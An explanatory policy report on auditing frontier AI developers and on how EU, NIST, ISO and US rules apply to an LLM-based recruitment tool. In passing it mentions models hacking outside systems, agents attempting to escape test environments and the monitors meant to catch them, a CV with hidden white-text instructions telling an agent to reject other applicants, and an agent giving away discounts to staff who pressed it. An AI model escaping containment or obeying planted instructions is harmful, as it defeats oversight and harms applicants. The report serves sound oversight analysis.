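The most important open question is which standards the auditors will use. If each company writes its own minimum standards, an auditor could confirm that the company follows them without judging whether they are high enough. The six companies could instead agree on common standards at their meetings. Audits would then be easier to compare, but companies that compete on speed have a reason to keep the common minimum low.

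Better criteria may come from Britain. The AI Security Institute's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026), published less than two weeks after the accord, proposes working with developers on practices that could later inform formal technical standards. The institute does not intend to make these practices compulsory. The first auditors will probably start before the practices are ready.

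The companies have also not agreed on who is qualified to audit them. A large accounting firm knows how to collect evidence and resist pressure from a client, but may not be able to tell whether a model evaluation was done well. A small research group may be able to judge the evaluation but lack those auditing skills. ISO/IEC 42006 requires certification auditors to have a year of AI experience, which would be little preparation for examining a frontier developer.

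An auditor's access matters as much as its skill. An auditor that sees only finished reports cannot find out which tests the company left out of them. To check the controls properly, it may need to read internal messages, question staff privately and run tests on unreleased models. Companies have good reason to limit this access, because an auditor's computer could be an easy target for someone trying to steal a model. A company could manage this risk by having the auditor work on its premises and machines, but it could then see what the auditor was looking for.

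The accord has the auditor report to a committee of the company's board and doesn't promise the public access to the findings. The public may learn a little through California's disclosure rules, but a developer could comply by describing an auditor's role in its risk assessments without publishing the auditor's criticisms.

An audit can also be out of date by the time it arrives. Krywko observes in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that AI systems are evolving faster than the methods for evaluating them. An annual report suits a company's accounts, which cover a year that has ended, better than it suits models that are still changing.

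### For and against self-policing

Supporters argue that the government gets further by working with AI companies than by regulating them. The vice president praised this approach on the day of the signing, according to *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026). Shri Narayanan, an engineering professor at the University of Southern California, told Rugaber and colleagues that the accord balances regulation with the freedom to innovate, including in safety. Londono (2026), writing for the libertarian Cato Institute in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, also calls the accord a positive step in many ways but thinks it leaves other questions about governing frontier AI unanswered.

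The best practical argument for the accord is its speed. The companies agreed to hire auditors within about three months, whereas the EU's high-risk duties will start more than three years after legislators adopted the AI Act. The first audits could show Congress which methods work before it writes any of them into law, but only if someone outside the companies reads the audits.

Another reason Trump gave for relying on the companies was that frontier models are so complex that it is hard for an outsider to "get into" them. This is true, but it is a reason to give auditors more access and time, and the accord's third layer relies on outsiders anyway.

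Critics doubt that the companies' interests match the public's. Robin Jia, a computer scientist at the same university as Narayanan, was sceptical of putting "so much faith in self-policing" and pointed to the recent hacking incidents. Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center said that only strong legal liability, regulation and an end to the race between developers could reduce the risks.

A report published on the day of the signing supports the critics. According to Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, The New York Times found that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. If that is right, the company already had people who could see the danger but no one who could make managers listen. An outside auditor adds little in such a case unless the board acts on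 the auditor's findings.

Amodei and Zuckerberg called the accord a start, whereas David Sacks, an AI adviser to Trump, said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety.

### The Senate bill and other compulsory schemes

In September 2025, Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which would make safety reviews compulsory. The bill would set up a testing programme in the Department of Energy and prohibit developers from deploying an advanced AI system without taking part, with fines of at least $1 million a day.

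The bill had not become law when the companies signed the accord a year later. Duball said Congress was at an impasse and noted that Trump opposed federal legislation. House Speaker Mike Johnson said that technical progress had made the House's earlier proposals obsolete and that consensus was hard to reach. Any bill that Congress does not pass before its term ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse and have to be reintroduced.

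Others want the government to do more of the checking. *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026) proposes that federal agencies define hazard levels for AI, as they do for nuclear facilities, and specify the safeguards for each level. Independent examiners would work inside the developers, much as federal supervisors do at the largest banks. This would answer two of the questions the accord leaves open, since auditors would have common criteria and would be present while the company makes its decisions. But agencies would have to agree on thresholds that experts still dispute, and they would have six months to publish the levels.

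In December, Microsoft called for government testing of the most advanced models to become mandatory before release. Its *AI Safety Can't Wait* (2026) combines this with evaluation by the developer and assessment by qualified third parties, with outside scrutiny increasing with the risk. Private auditors would therefore do most of the work, and the government would be brought in for the gravest dangers. Executive Order 14409 also provides for government testing, but only if the developer agrees.

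### What an internal audit team can do

The accord's second layer resembles internal audit, which banks and other large companies have used for decades. Internal auditors are employees, but they do not run the activities they examine, and they report to the board as well as to managers. Jonas Schuett argued in *Frontier AI Developers Need an Internal Audit Function* (2023) that such a team could find weaknesses in a developer's risk management, give the board more accurate information about the risks, and receive reports from whistleblowers.

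Internal auditors have some advantages over outsiders. They can follow a model from its first training run to its release, and they know whom to ask when a document is missing. The company also has less reason to keep secrets from its own staff. An internal team could notice in March that engineers had switched off a monitor to speed up a test, whereas an external auditor visiting in October might find no trace of it.

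The weakness of internal auditors is that the company controls their pay and careers. Internal audit works better if a board committee appoints its head, sets that person's pay, has to approve a dismissal, and meets the head without managers present. Managers would then know that the board would hear about any warning they ignored.

External auditors might repeat a sample of the internal team's checks and, if the results match, rely on the team for the rest. This would save scarce expertise. But if the team is weak or under pressure from managers, an auditor that relies on it will repeat its mistakes.

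### Four levels of assurance

In *Frontier AI Auditing* (January 2026), Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, and colleagues propose that outside auditors use confidential information to verify what developers claim about safety and security, and to compare developers' systems and practices with relevant standards. Customers need to know how thorough an audit was, so the paper defines four AI Assurance Levels, AAL-1 to AAL-4, which describe how much confidence an audit justifies.

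An AAL-1 audit examines a system for a limited time and with limited access, much like the outside testing that developers already buy, and the auditor has to take much of what the company provides on trust. At AAL-2 and AAL-3, auditors see progressively more and take less on trust. AAL-4 is continuous verification designed to work even if the developer is trying to deceive the auditor, and would be strong enough to support an international treaty.

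The difference is easiest to see with a single claim, such as "our monitors catch agents that try to leave the test environment":

- At AAL-1, an auditor might read the company's test results and attempt some escapes with one model. It could conclude that the monitor caught those attempts on that system.
- With the wider access of AAL-2, it might also interview staff and read records of how the company uses its models internally. It could then judge whether employees normally switch the monitor on.
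- At AAL-3, it might select the records itself and follow them over a longer period, which would make it much harder for the company to show only its successes.
- At AAL-4, it would need a way to detect test environments or models that the company had hidden from it.

Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as a baseline for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. The accord's signatories have not committed to any level. A brief AAL-1 examination would arguably satisfy their promise to use an external auditor, but it would be poorly suited to the problems of 2026, several of which arose during internal testing. An auditor would need to see how the company runs its tests, which requires access closer to AAL-2.

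The scale would also make public claims more precise, since "audited at AAL-1" indicates a limit on the audit that "independently audited" does not. Someone would still have to check that an auditor had worked at the level it reported.

### When the client chooses and pays

The companies that signed the accord will choose and pay their own auditors. An auditor who writes a harsh report may lose the contract, and other developers may hear about the report. A careful audit also costs more than a superficial one and is more likely to embarrass the client, so without rules careful firms are at a disadvantage. A professional auditor makes this case in *I audit tech companies for a living* (Federal News Network, 2026), arguing that a credible market protects good auditors from being undercut by those who do not do the work properly.

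Audits of companies' environmental and social performance have suffered from similar conflicts of interest, as well as unclear standards and poor access. *Outsider Oversight* warns from this experience that AI audits could have the same problems, and that companies may ignore the results. American financial auditing has a partial solution to conflicts of interest. Since 2002, a committee of a listed company's board has had to hire the auditor, and a separate oversight body inspects the audit firms, but the company still pays the auditor.

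Deborah Raji, who studies algorithmic audits, proposed a similar body for AI at a Stanford conference in 2021. Stanford HAI's *Third-Party Auditor Access for AI Accountability* describes her proposal. The board would certify auditors, set standards and oversee audits, while regulators would ensure that certified auditors could get the data they needed. A national system for reporting incidents would help identify the most urgent audits. The accord creates none of these institutions, although its task force could ask the companies to support them.

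### The Gujarat experiment

The best evidence on how to reduce this conflict comes from factories in Gujarat, India. The state required many industrial plants to have private auditors measure their pollution and report to the state regulator. The plants chose and paid the auditors. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan tested a different arrangement with 473 plants over two years.

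About half of the plants, chosen at random, kept the old system. For the others, the researchers and the regulator changed several things at once:

- They assigned an auditor to each plant at random.
- A central fund paid the auditors a fixed fee, so a plant could not reward a good report or refuse to pay for a bad one.
- Other technical staff measured pollution again at a random sample of plants soon after the auditor's visit. These repeat measurements are called back-checks.
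- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were accurate.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the legal limit for particulates (fine solid matter in smoke), when 59% actually did. Many of the false readings fell just below the limit. Under the new system, auditors were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant met a standard.

More honest reports also led the plants to pollute less. Average emissions fell by 0.21 standard deviations compared with plants under the old system, and the biggest polluters made most of the reductions. The plants were assigned at random, so the result cannot be due to better-run plants choosing better auditors. But the plants received all the changes together, so the experiment gives only limited evidence on how much each one contributed.

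### How far the result transfers to AI

Paying auditors centrally would be the easiest part to copy. The six companies could each pay into a fund, and an independent body could use it to hire the auditors at a fee that covers a thorough examination. The cost would be tiny compared with the billions the companies spend on computing. This arrangement would also protect auditors better than the accord does, because a single developer could no longer end a firm's contract over a bad report.

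Random assignment is harder with so few auditors. Gujarat had hundreds of plants that needed similar measurements, whereas a frontier audit requires people who understand a particular developer's software, security and models. Some firms will have advised one of the six developers or hired its former staff, and an administrator would have to exclude them from auditing that developer. If five firms were qualified and three had a conflict with a given developer, the administrator would choose at random between two. The developer still couldn't pick the more lenient firm, but it could guess who its next auditor might be and try to win favour in advance.

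Because there are only six clients, each is also worth a great deal to an auditor. An audit firm that served two of them would have a third of the market, and might worry about offending the whole group even if a central fund paid it. Auditors with other clients, such as banks or government agencies, would have less reason to worry about this.

Back-checks, in which a second team repeats some of an auditor's tests, could work well for some parts of an AI audit. The second team can run the same test on a stored copy of a model, whereas a chimney's emissions vary between measurements. If the second team repeats a random 20% of the tests, an auditor that has falsified one result has a 20% chance of being caught. If it has falsified five, and each has the same independent chance of selection, the probability of catching at least one is 1 − 0.8⁵, or about 67%. A government institute could do this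 work, since it already tests models and doesn't depend on developers for its income.

Judgements are harder to repeat, because two honest auditors may disagree about whether a company responded quickly enough to a warning. Such a disagreement would not show that either was biased, so back-checks of judgements would need to focus on the underlying facts, such as whether the auditor interviewed the people it listed and reported the problems they described.

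The greatest difference is what happens after an honest report. Gujarat's plants faced legal pollution limits, and the regulator could punish serious violations or even close a plant, so owners had a reason to install better equipment once they could no longer rely on auditors to hide the problem. The accord has no such limits, and its auditors report to the company's own board. Copying the payment system alone would probably make the reports more truthful, but the evidence from Gujarat gives much less reason to expect developers to change their behavior.

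Researchers also could not easily repeat the experiment with the six signatories. There are 20 ways to randomly assign three companies to a new system and leave three under the old one. Even if all three companies under the new system did better than all three others, chance alone would produce that result one time in 20. Researchers would learn more from a trial among the many companies that build products on frontier models, but less about the developers with the most dangerous models.

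## Where the requirements overlap and where they leave gaps

Even a thorough audit of a frontier developer would reveal little about the products that other companies build on its models. For example, a small European company might sell a CV-screening tool to employers in Portugal, New York City and Texas. The tool would send each CV and job description to another company's general-purpose model, get back a score and show recruiters a ranked shortlist.

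To stress-test the EU's AI Act, Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues (2026), in *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment*, chose almost the same tool, because the tool's provider must supply evidence about a model it did not build. Working with developers and compliance staff at a bank, they turned Articles 9 to 15 and Annex IV of the Act into a checklist of questions for the provider.

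The requirements differ by market. In the EU, from 2 December 2027, the company will have to do its own assessment of the tool before selling new versions. In New York City, the employer needs an independent bias audit if it gives the score enough weight. Texas requires no check before sale, but a company accused of intentional discrimination may have a defence if it found the violation itself.

### Evidence the company can reuse

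The company can use one risk register for Article 9 of the AI Act, NIST's Map function and the risk assessment in ISO/IEC 42001. Because the model belongs to someone else, the register also needs entries for issues such as limited transparency, biased outputs and updates outside the provider's control, which Punzi and colleagues' checklist covers. In Texas, a dated entry could help show that an internal review found a problem.

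**Data documentation** can also be reused across Article 10, ISO's data controls and NIST's advice to document test sets. The company did not train the model, so the data it can document best is its set of test CVs, including where they came from, which languages they cover and which groups of applicants they represent. If these records show that the CVs are all Portuguese, the company needs new ones for Texas.

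**Test results** are harder to reuse because each regime may need a different calculation. Suppose 400 women and 600 men apply for jobs, and experienced recruiters judge 150 of the women and 300 of the men to be qualified. The tool selects 120 of the qualified women, 240 of the qualified men and nobody else. It finds 80% of the qualified applicants in both groups, which the company could report as equal accuracy. But it selects 30% of all women and 40% of all men, so the impact ratio for a New York audit is 0.30 ÷ 0.40 = 0.75.

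A company that kept only the 80% figures could not calculate the 0.75, so it should store the individual results as well as the summary. An independent auditor still has to do the New York calculation, normally with data from employers that use the tool. The auditor also needs applicants' race or ethnicity, which a European test may not have recorded.

The oversight plan explains how recruiters can understand, question and overrule a score. It helps meet Article 14 and ISO's controls on the use of AI. It also affects whether New York's audit law applies, since an employer that gives the score less weight than other criteria may not be covered. In the EU, the plan would not normally change whether the tool is high-risk, because that depends on the tool's intended purpose.

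Monitoring a system after sale can help meet the requirements in every market. Punzi and colleagues suggest logging inputs and outputs and setting automatic alerts for when the difference between groups passes a threshold. The logs would support the EU's monitoring duty, NIST's Manage function and ISO's yearly audits, and could supply data for New York's annual audit. If employers hold the logs, the company needs a contract that gives it access.

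### What it must produce separately

Shared evidence does not produce shared decisions. Someone still has to reach and sign a separate conclusion for each regime:

- **EU:** the company completes the internal control procedure, signs the declaration of conformity, adds the CE mark and registers the tool.
- **New York City:** an independent auditor produces the bias audit, and the employer publishes a summary and notifies applicants. The company can arrange the audit for its customers.
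- **ISO/IEC 42001:** if the company wants a certificate, a certifier has to audit its management system.
- **Texas:** the company needs no document in advance, but must be able to answer the attorney general's questions after a complaint.

The company cannot order a government test of the model in the same way, and any test an institute has already run probably did not cover fairness in hiring.

The five questions from the start of this account bring out the differences:

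| Question | EU AI Act, high-risk systems | NIST framework | ISO/IEC 42001 | Government testing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who checks? | The provider for most listed uses; an outside body for some biometric systems and products | The organisation, which may invite outsiders | The organisation, then a certifier it chooses | A government institute, usually with the developer's cooperation |
| What do they examine? | A system and its provider's quality management | How the organisation handles AI risks | The organisation's AI management within a stated scope | A model's capabilities and safeguards |
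| Against what criterion? | Legal requirements, with most of the detailed standards still missing | Outcomes the organisation selects and its own risk tolerance | The standard's clauses and the controls the organisation needs | Baselines the testers choose, with no general pass mark |
| When? | Before sale and after a substantial modification, with monitoring in between | Throughout the system's life | Before certification, then every year | Before or after release |
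| What follows from failure? | No lawful sale; possible recall and fines | No penalty from NIST | No certificate, or its suspension or withdrawal | The developer decides, unless the government uses another legal power |

### Why a table of matching clauses can mislead

Because much of the evidence is reusable, companies often match the frameworks' requirements in a crosswalk and check them off together. Dhiman agrees that one set of records can serve several frameworks, but identifies three differences between the frameworks that matching clauses cannot remove.

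The first is legal status. The CV company could match every clause of ISO/IEC 42001 to an article of the AI Act and still have no legal proof of conformity. One check counts as another only where a law provides for it. For example, a product that meets the cybersecurity requirements of the EU's Cyber Resilience Act is deemed to meet those in Article 15 of the AI Act (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, *AI Agents Under EU Law*, 2026). The CV company might benefit from this if it sells installed software, but a tool that runs only as a web service may fall outside the Cyber Resilience Act.

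The frameworks also apply to different things. The AI Act regulates systems and companies in particular roles, NIST's framework organises the work of managing risk, and ISO/IEC 42001 covers an organisation. Suppose the CV company has one data policy for all its products. An ISO auditor could accept the policy and a sample of records as evidence that the company controls its data. For Article 10, the company would have to show that the data for this particular tool are suitable. One policy may therefore be relevant to several legal duties without fully meeting any of them.

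Finally, the three frameworks define risk differently. The AI Act treats recruitment as high-risk because it is on the Act's list. NIST asks the company to measure risk in context, and ISO lets the company assess risk against criteria it sets itself. The CV tool could do very well in every bias test and still be high-risk in law. Dhiman recommends recording each result separately, so that nobody substitutes a favourable measurement for the legal classification.

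Dhiman's alternative to an ordinary crosswalk is a single register that links each control to its sources and to the evidence for it. This would make gaps easier to see. Nobody has yet tested the design on a portfolio of real systems, so it is unknown how much work it would save.

Some academic crosswalks are much looser. *Building the ethical AI framework of the future* (2026) matches checks during development to the AI Act and NIST's framework. One row links measurements of data to "bias; data quality" under the Act and to the Measure and Manage functions in NIST's framework. The crosswalk is explicitly meant to align the purposes of controls, not to show compliance article by article. The CV company can use such a row as a reminder to test for bias, but the row doesn't specify which groups to compare or how large a difference is acceptable.

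### One matched pair: Article 9 and Manage 1.3

Article 9 of the AI Act and NIST's Manage 1.3 both cover what a company does about a risk it has found, so a crosswalk would reasonably pair them. Suppose the CV tool wrongly rejects 12% of qualified applicants over 55 and 7% of younger ones. The company finds that hiding graduation dates from the model would cut the difference from five percentage points to one, with almost no loss of accuracy.

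Under Manage 1.3, the company can reduce, transfer, avoid or accept the risk. It could leave the tool unchanged, write down its reasons and require employers to pay any damages. That would be a documented response, but a poor one for older applicants.

Article 9 is stricter because the provider must eliminate or reduce the risks it has identified as far as technically feasible through design, and the remaining risk must be acceptable. Hiding the dates is a feasible design change, so a contract that moves the cost to employers would not be enough. The company would have to hide the dates or find something at least as effective, then test the tool again.

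Meeting Article 9 also doesn't complete everything in NIST's framework. The article covers risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, and only those the provider can reasonably address through design, development or technical information. Manage 1.3 applies to any risk the company has given high priority. If the tool overlooks so many good candidates that employers lose money, NIST's framework calls for a response even if the errors affect all groups equally and violate nobody's rights.

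### Models used only inside the developer

*Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) examines AI systems that developers make available only within their own organisations. These often have fewer safeguards and more access to sensitive systems than public products. Customers and independent researchers never see them, so they cannot report problems.

Suppose the model maker uses an unreleased model to screen its own job applicants in Europe. The AI Act probably covers this, since it applies to systems a company puts into service for its own use, and recruitment is a listed use. Pistillo (2025), in *Internal Deployment in the AI Act*, concludes that internal use can trigger the Act, but treats the question as open. Because the model already screens real applicants, it probably wouldn't qualify for the exemption for research and development before a system is put into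 service, or the one for systems developed and used solely for scientific research.

Using the model to help design its successor is a harder case. AI research is not on the high-risk list, so the main duties would be those for general-purpose models. Pistillo argues that these duties can begin once the developer builds the model into a system for internal use. But Kwon and Casper point out that the EU's Code of Practice requires a detailed model report only when a model goes on the market. Until then, the AI Office would mainly see the developer's general safety framework.

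California and New York come closest to filling this gap because their laws expressly cover internal use and require regular confidential summaries of its risks. Large developers must also review their risk assessments when deciding whether to use a model "extensively" inside the company, but neither law defines that word. Kwon and Casper note that New York's law requires developers to register, while California's protects whistleblowers. A state with both provisions would know which companies to watch and be more likely to hear from their employees.

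### Agents that act across many systems

The next version of the CV tool might be an agent. Nannini and colleagues describe recruitment agents that rank applicants, book interviews through a calendar, write rejection emails and question candidates by chat. They advise providers to begin by listing all the agent's external actions, the data and systems involved, and the people affected, because these determine which laws apply.

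As a rule of thumb, Spain's data protection agency reportedly advises against letting an AI agent combine three things without human oversight: processing untrusted input, accessing sensitive data and taking autonomous action that affects people. An AI recruitment agent could easily do all three. An applicant might hide an instruction in white text on a CV, telling the agent to reject everyone else. The trick would be less likely to work if a recruiter had to approve each rejection.

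Such an agent is hard to test because measuring accuracy requires a clear idea of the right answer. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) illustrates this with an experiment in which Anthropic's model Claude ran a small office shop. Claude found suppliers and managed stock competently, but sold metal cubes below cost and gave steep discounts to employees who asked. An average score would have hidden these failures. A recruitment agent might similarly rank CVs well but offer the only convenient interview times to people who argue with it.

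The AI Act, supplemented by the Code of Practice, comes closest to covering this. Gardhouse and colleagues report that draft guidelines from May 2026 treat a general-purpose system as high-risk unless its provider consistently excludes high-risk uses in all its materials. A disclaimer is not enough if such uses remain foreseeable. The Code also requires model makers to test how a model behaves when it can use tools. But if an employer's agent negotiates with applicants' agents, no single provider can see the whole interaction. Gardhouse and colleagues suggest pooling information in the AI Office or another central body.

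### Updates after the assessment

The model maker may update its model without changing the name, so the CV tool could give different scores even though its provider has changed nothing. Punzi and colleagues recommend controlling which version the tool uses, watching for unusual results and having a fallback. The provider can control the version only if the model maker keeps old versions available for long enough.

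The AI Act requires a new assessment when a change that the provider did not plan for affects compliance. *Update Opacity* (2026) shows that new data, new alert thresholds and corrections to a known fault may all affect compliance, so the provider cannot look only for changes to the model itself.

Providers can avoid some reassessments by describing planned changes in advance. *One Checkpoint, Many Runs* (2026) compares this with plans that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can authorise for medical devices. Under an FDA plan, the maker may retrain its software without a new application if it follows an agreed procedure and the result meets agreed criteria. The EU's internal control route works similarly, but no regulator approves the plan beforehand.

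The same paper proposes that developers of retrained models state how often a training run misses its criteria. This could matter a great deal to the CV company if it began training its own version. If it retrained monthly and each run had an independent 5% chance of failing, the chance of at least one failure in a year would be 1 − 0.95¹², or about 46%. Good test results in January would therefore not justify skipping the tests in June.

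Another proposal, *Conformance as a Distribution* (2026), would replace a simple finding of conformity with a claim that has a confidence level and an expiry date. It criticises the AI Act for specifying neither. The criticism applies well to self-assessed tools such as this one, but certificates from notified bodies do expire. The proposal would also treat any change to a system's recorded configuration as a substantial modification. This rule would be clear, but it could make the CV company repeat its assessment for trivial updates.

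The AI Act deals with updates more directly than the other regimes compared here, while ISO's auditors normally return only once a year. Both approaches may miss changes in AI agents. Nannini and colleagues point out that an agent's accumulated memory can change its behaviour without a software update. They conclude that a high-risk agent cannot currently meet the Act's requirements if its provider cannot trace such drift.

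### Responsibility split between two companies

The CV company is legally responsible for its tool's conformity, but the model maker has much of the relevant information. Punzi and colleagues found that the AI Act gives authorities more of this information than it gives the CV company. Authorities can obtain a detailed account of the model's design and training under Annex XI, while the company is entitled only to the more general information in Annex XII. The Code of Practice largely keeps this division.

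Suppose the tool gives lower scores to people with career breaks. The company can measure the effect by submitting pairs of CVs that differ only in the break. If the model is closed, the company cannot examine it to find the cause, and may not learn whether the model maker has tested for the same problem. With an open model, the company's engineers could also study the model's internal workings and run their own tests after every change.

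Article 25 of the Act requires the two companies to agree in writing on the information, technical access and help that the provider needs. The CV company should ask for advance notice of updates, test results relevant to recruitment and permission to keep using an old version. It may not get them, because a small customer has little bargaining power. The AI Office is supposed to recommend voluntary contract terms, but Punzi and colleagues found that it had not yet published any.

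Several employees of the Italian bank Intesa Sanpaolo co-wrote the paper, and banks that build on other companies' models benefit from more disclosure. Model makers can fairly reply that detailed documents could reveal trade secrets. That is a reason to limit who sees them, but the CV company still needs the evidence.

Gardhouse and colleagues describe a "many-hands problem", in which each company controls part of an AI system and none sees all of its risks. The AI Act does more about this problem than the other regimes because it places legal duties on both suppliers and the organisations they supply. NIST and ISO advise or require organisations to manage their suppliers, but neither can make a supplier cooperate.

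### Harm to rights that tests do not measure

In the earlier example, the tool found 80% of the qualified women and men, but recruiters had decided who was qualified. If they undervalued women returning from a career break, a tool that copied their judgement would pass. New York's impact ratio does not depend on those judgements, but the audit covers only sex, race and ethnicity, so it would miss discrimination against older or disabled applicants.

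Article 86 of the AI Act gives people affected by certain high-risk decisions a right to an explanation from the deployer. An employer that uses such a tool to screen applicants must be able to explain the tool's role and the main elements of the decision. A recruiter who knows only that an applicant scored 62 cannot do this properly, and a closed model makes the reason for the score harder to find. Measuring the tool's error rate does not show whether a rejected applicant can get this explanation.

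The AI Act comes closest to protecting individual applicants, while ISO/IEC 42001 more broadly covers groups and society. Neither fully solves the problem. Gardhouse and colleagues judge that the Act does not adequately address the fairness of agents' decisions, and note that it does not itself give individuals a right to sue, though other EU laws do.

Better questions would help too. Punzi and colleagues developed theirs with academics and bank staff, and want to involve affected people and civil society groups next. A rejected applicant might ask how to correct a mistake in her file, a question a developer could easily overlook.

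### Test results that never reach the assessor

Suppose a government institute finds that the model behind the CV tool readily follows instructions hidden in documents. The institute tells the model maker and perhaps other agencies, but the CV company may never see the report, even though its tool reads documents from strangers. The model maker has to tell the company about the model's limitations in general terms, but a general warning is much less useful than the documents that got the model to follow hidden instructions.

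Regulators can also miss results. Kwon and Casper point out that California and New York ask for summaries of internal risk assessments without the underlying data. An official who reads that a risk is low cannot tell how many tests the developer ran or which ones it left out. In the EU, the CV company will give an authority its technical file only on request. It must investigate a serious incident, but Gardhouse and colleagues found no specific duty for system providers to report the outcome.

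The AI Act comes closest to closing this gap because authorities can demand documents and data, and the AI Office can evaluate general-purpose models itself. Using those powers requires skilled staff. Gardhouse and colleagues report that the AI Office had 125 staff in late 2025, spread across six units that also had many other tasks. METR, a private organisation that tests models, had 30 people working almost entirely on the risks of agents. Base pay for senior technical staff was $52,000 to $109,000 at the AI Office, compared with $126,000 to $175,000 at Britain's AI Security Institute. Unless the AI Office hires enough experienced testers, it may get a developer's results and still not notice which tests are missing.
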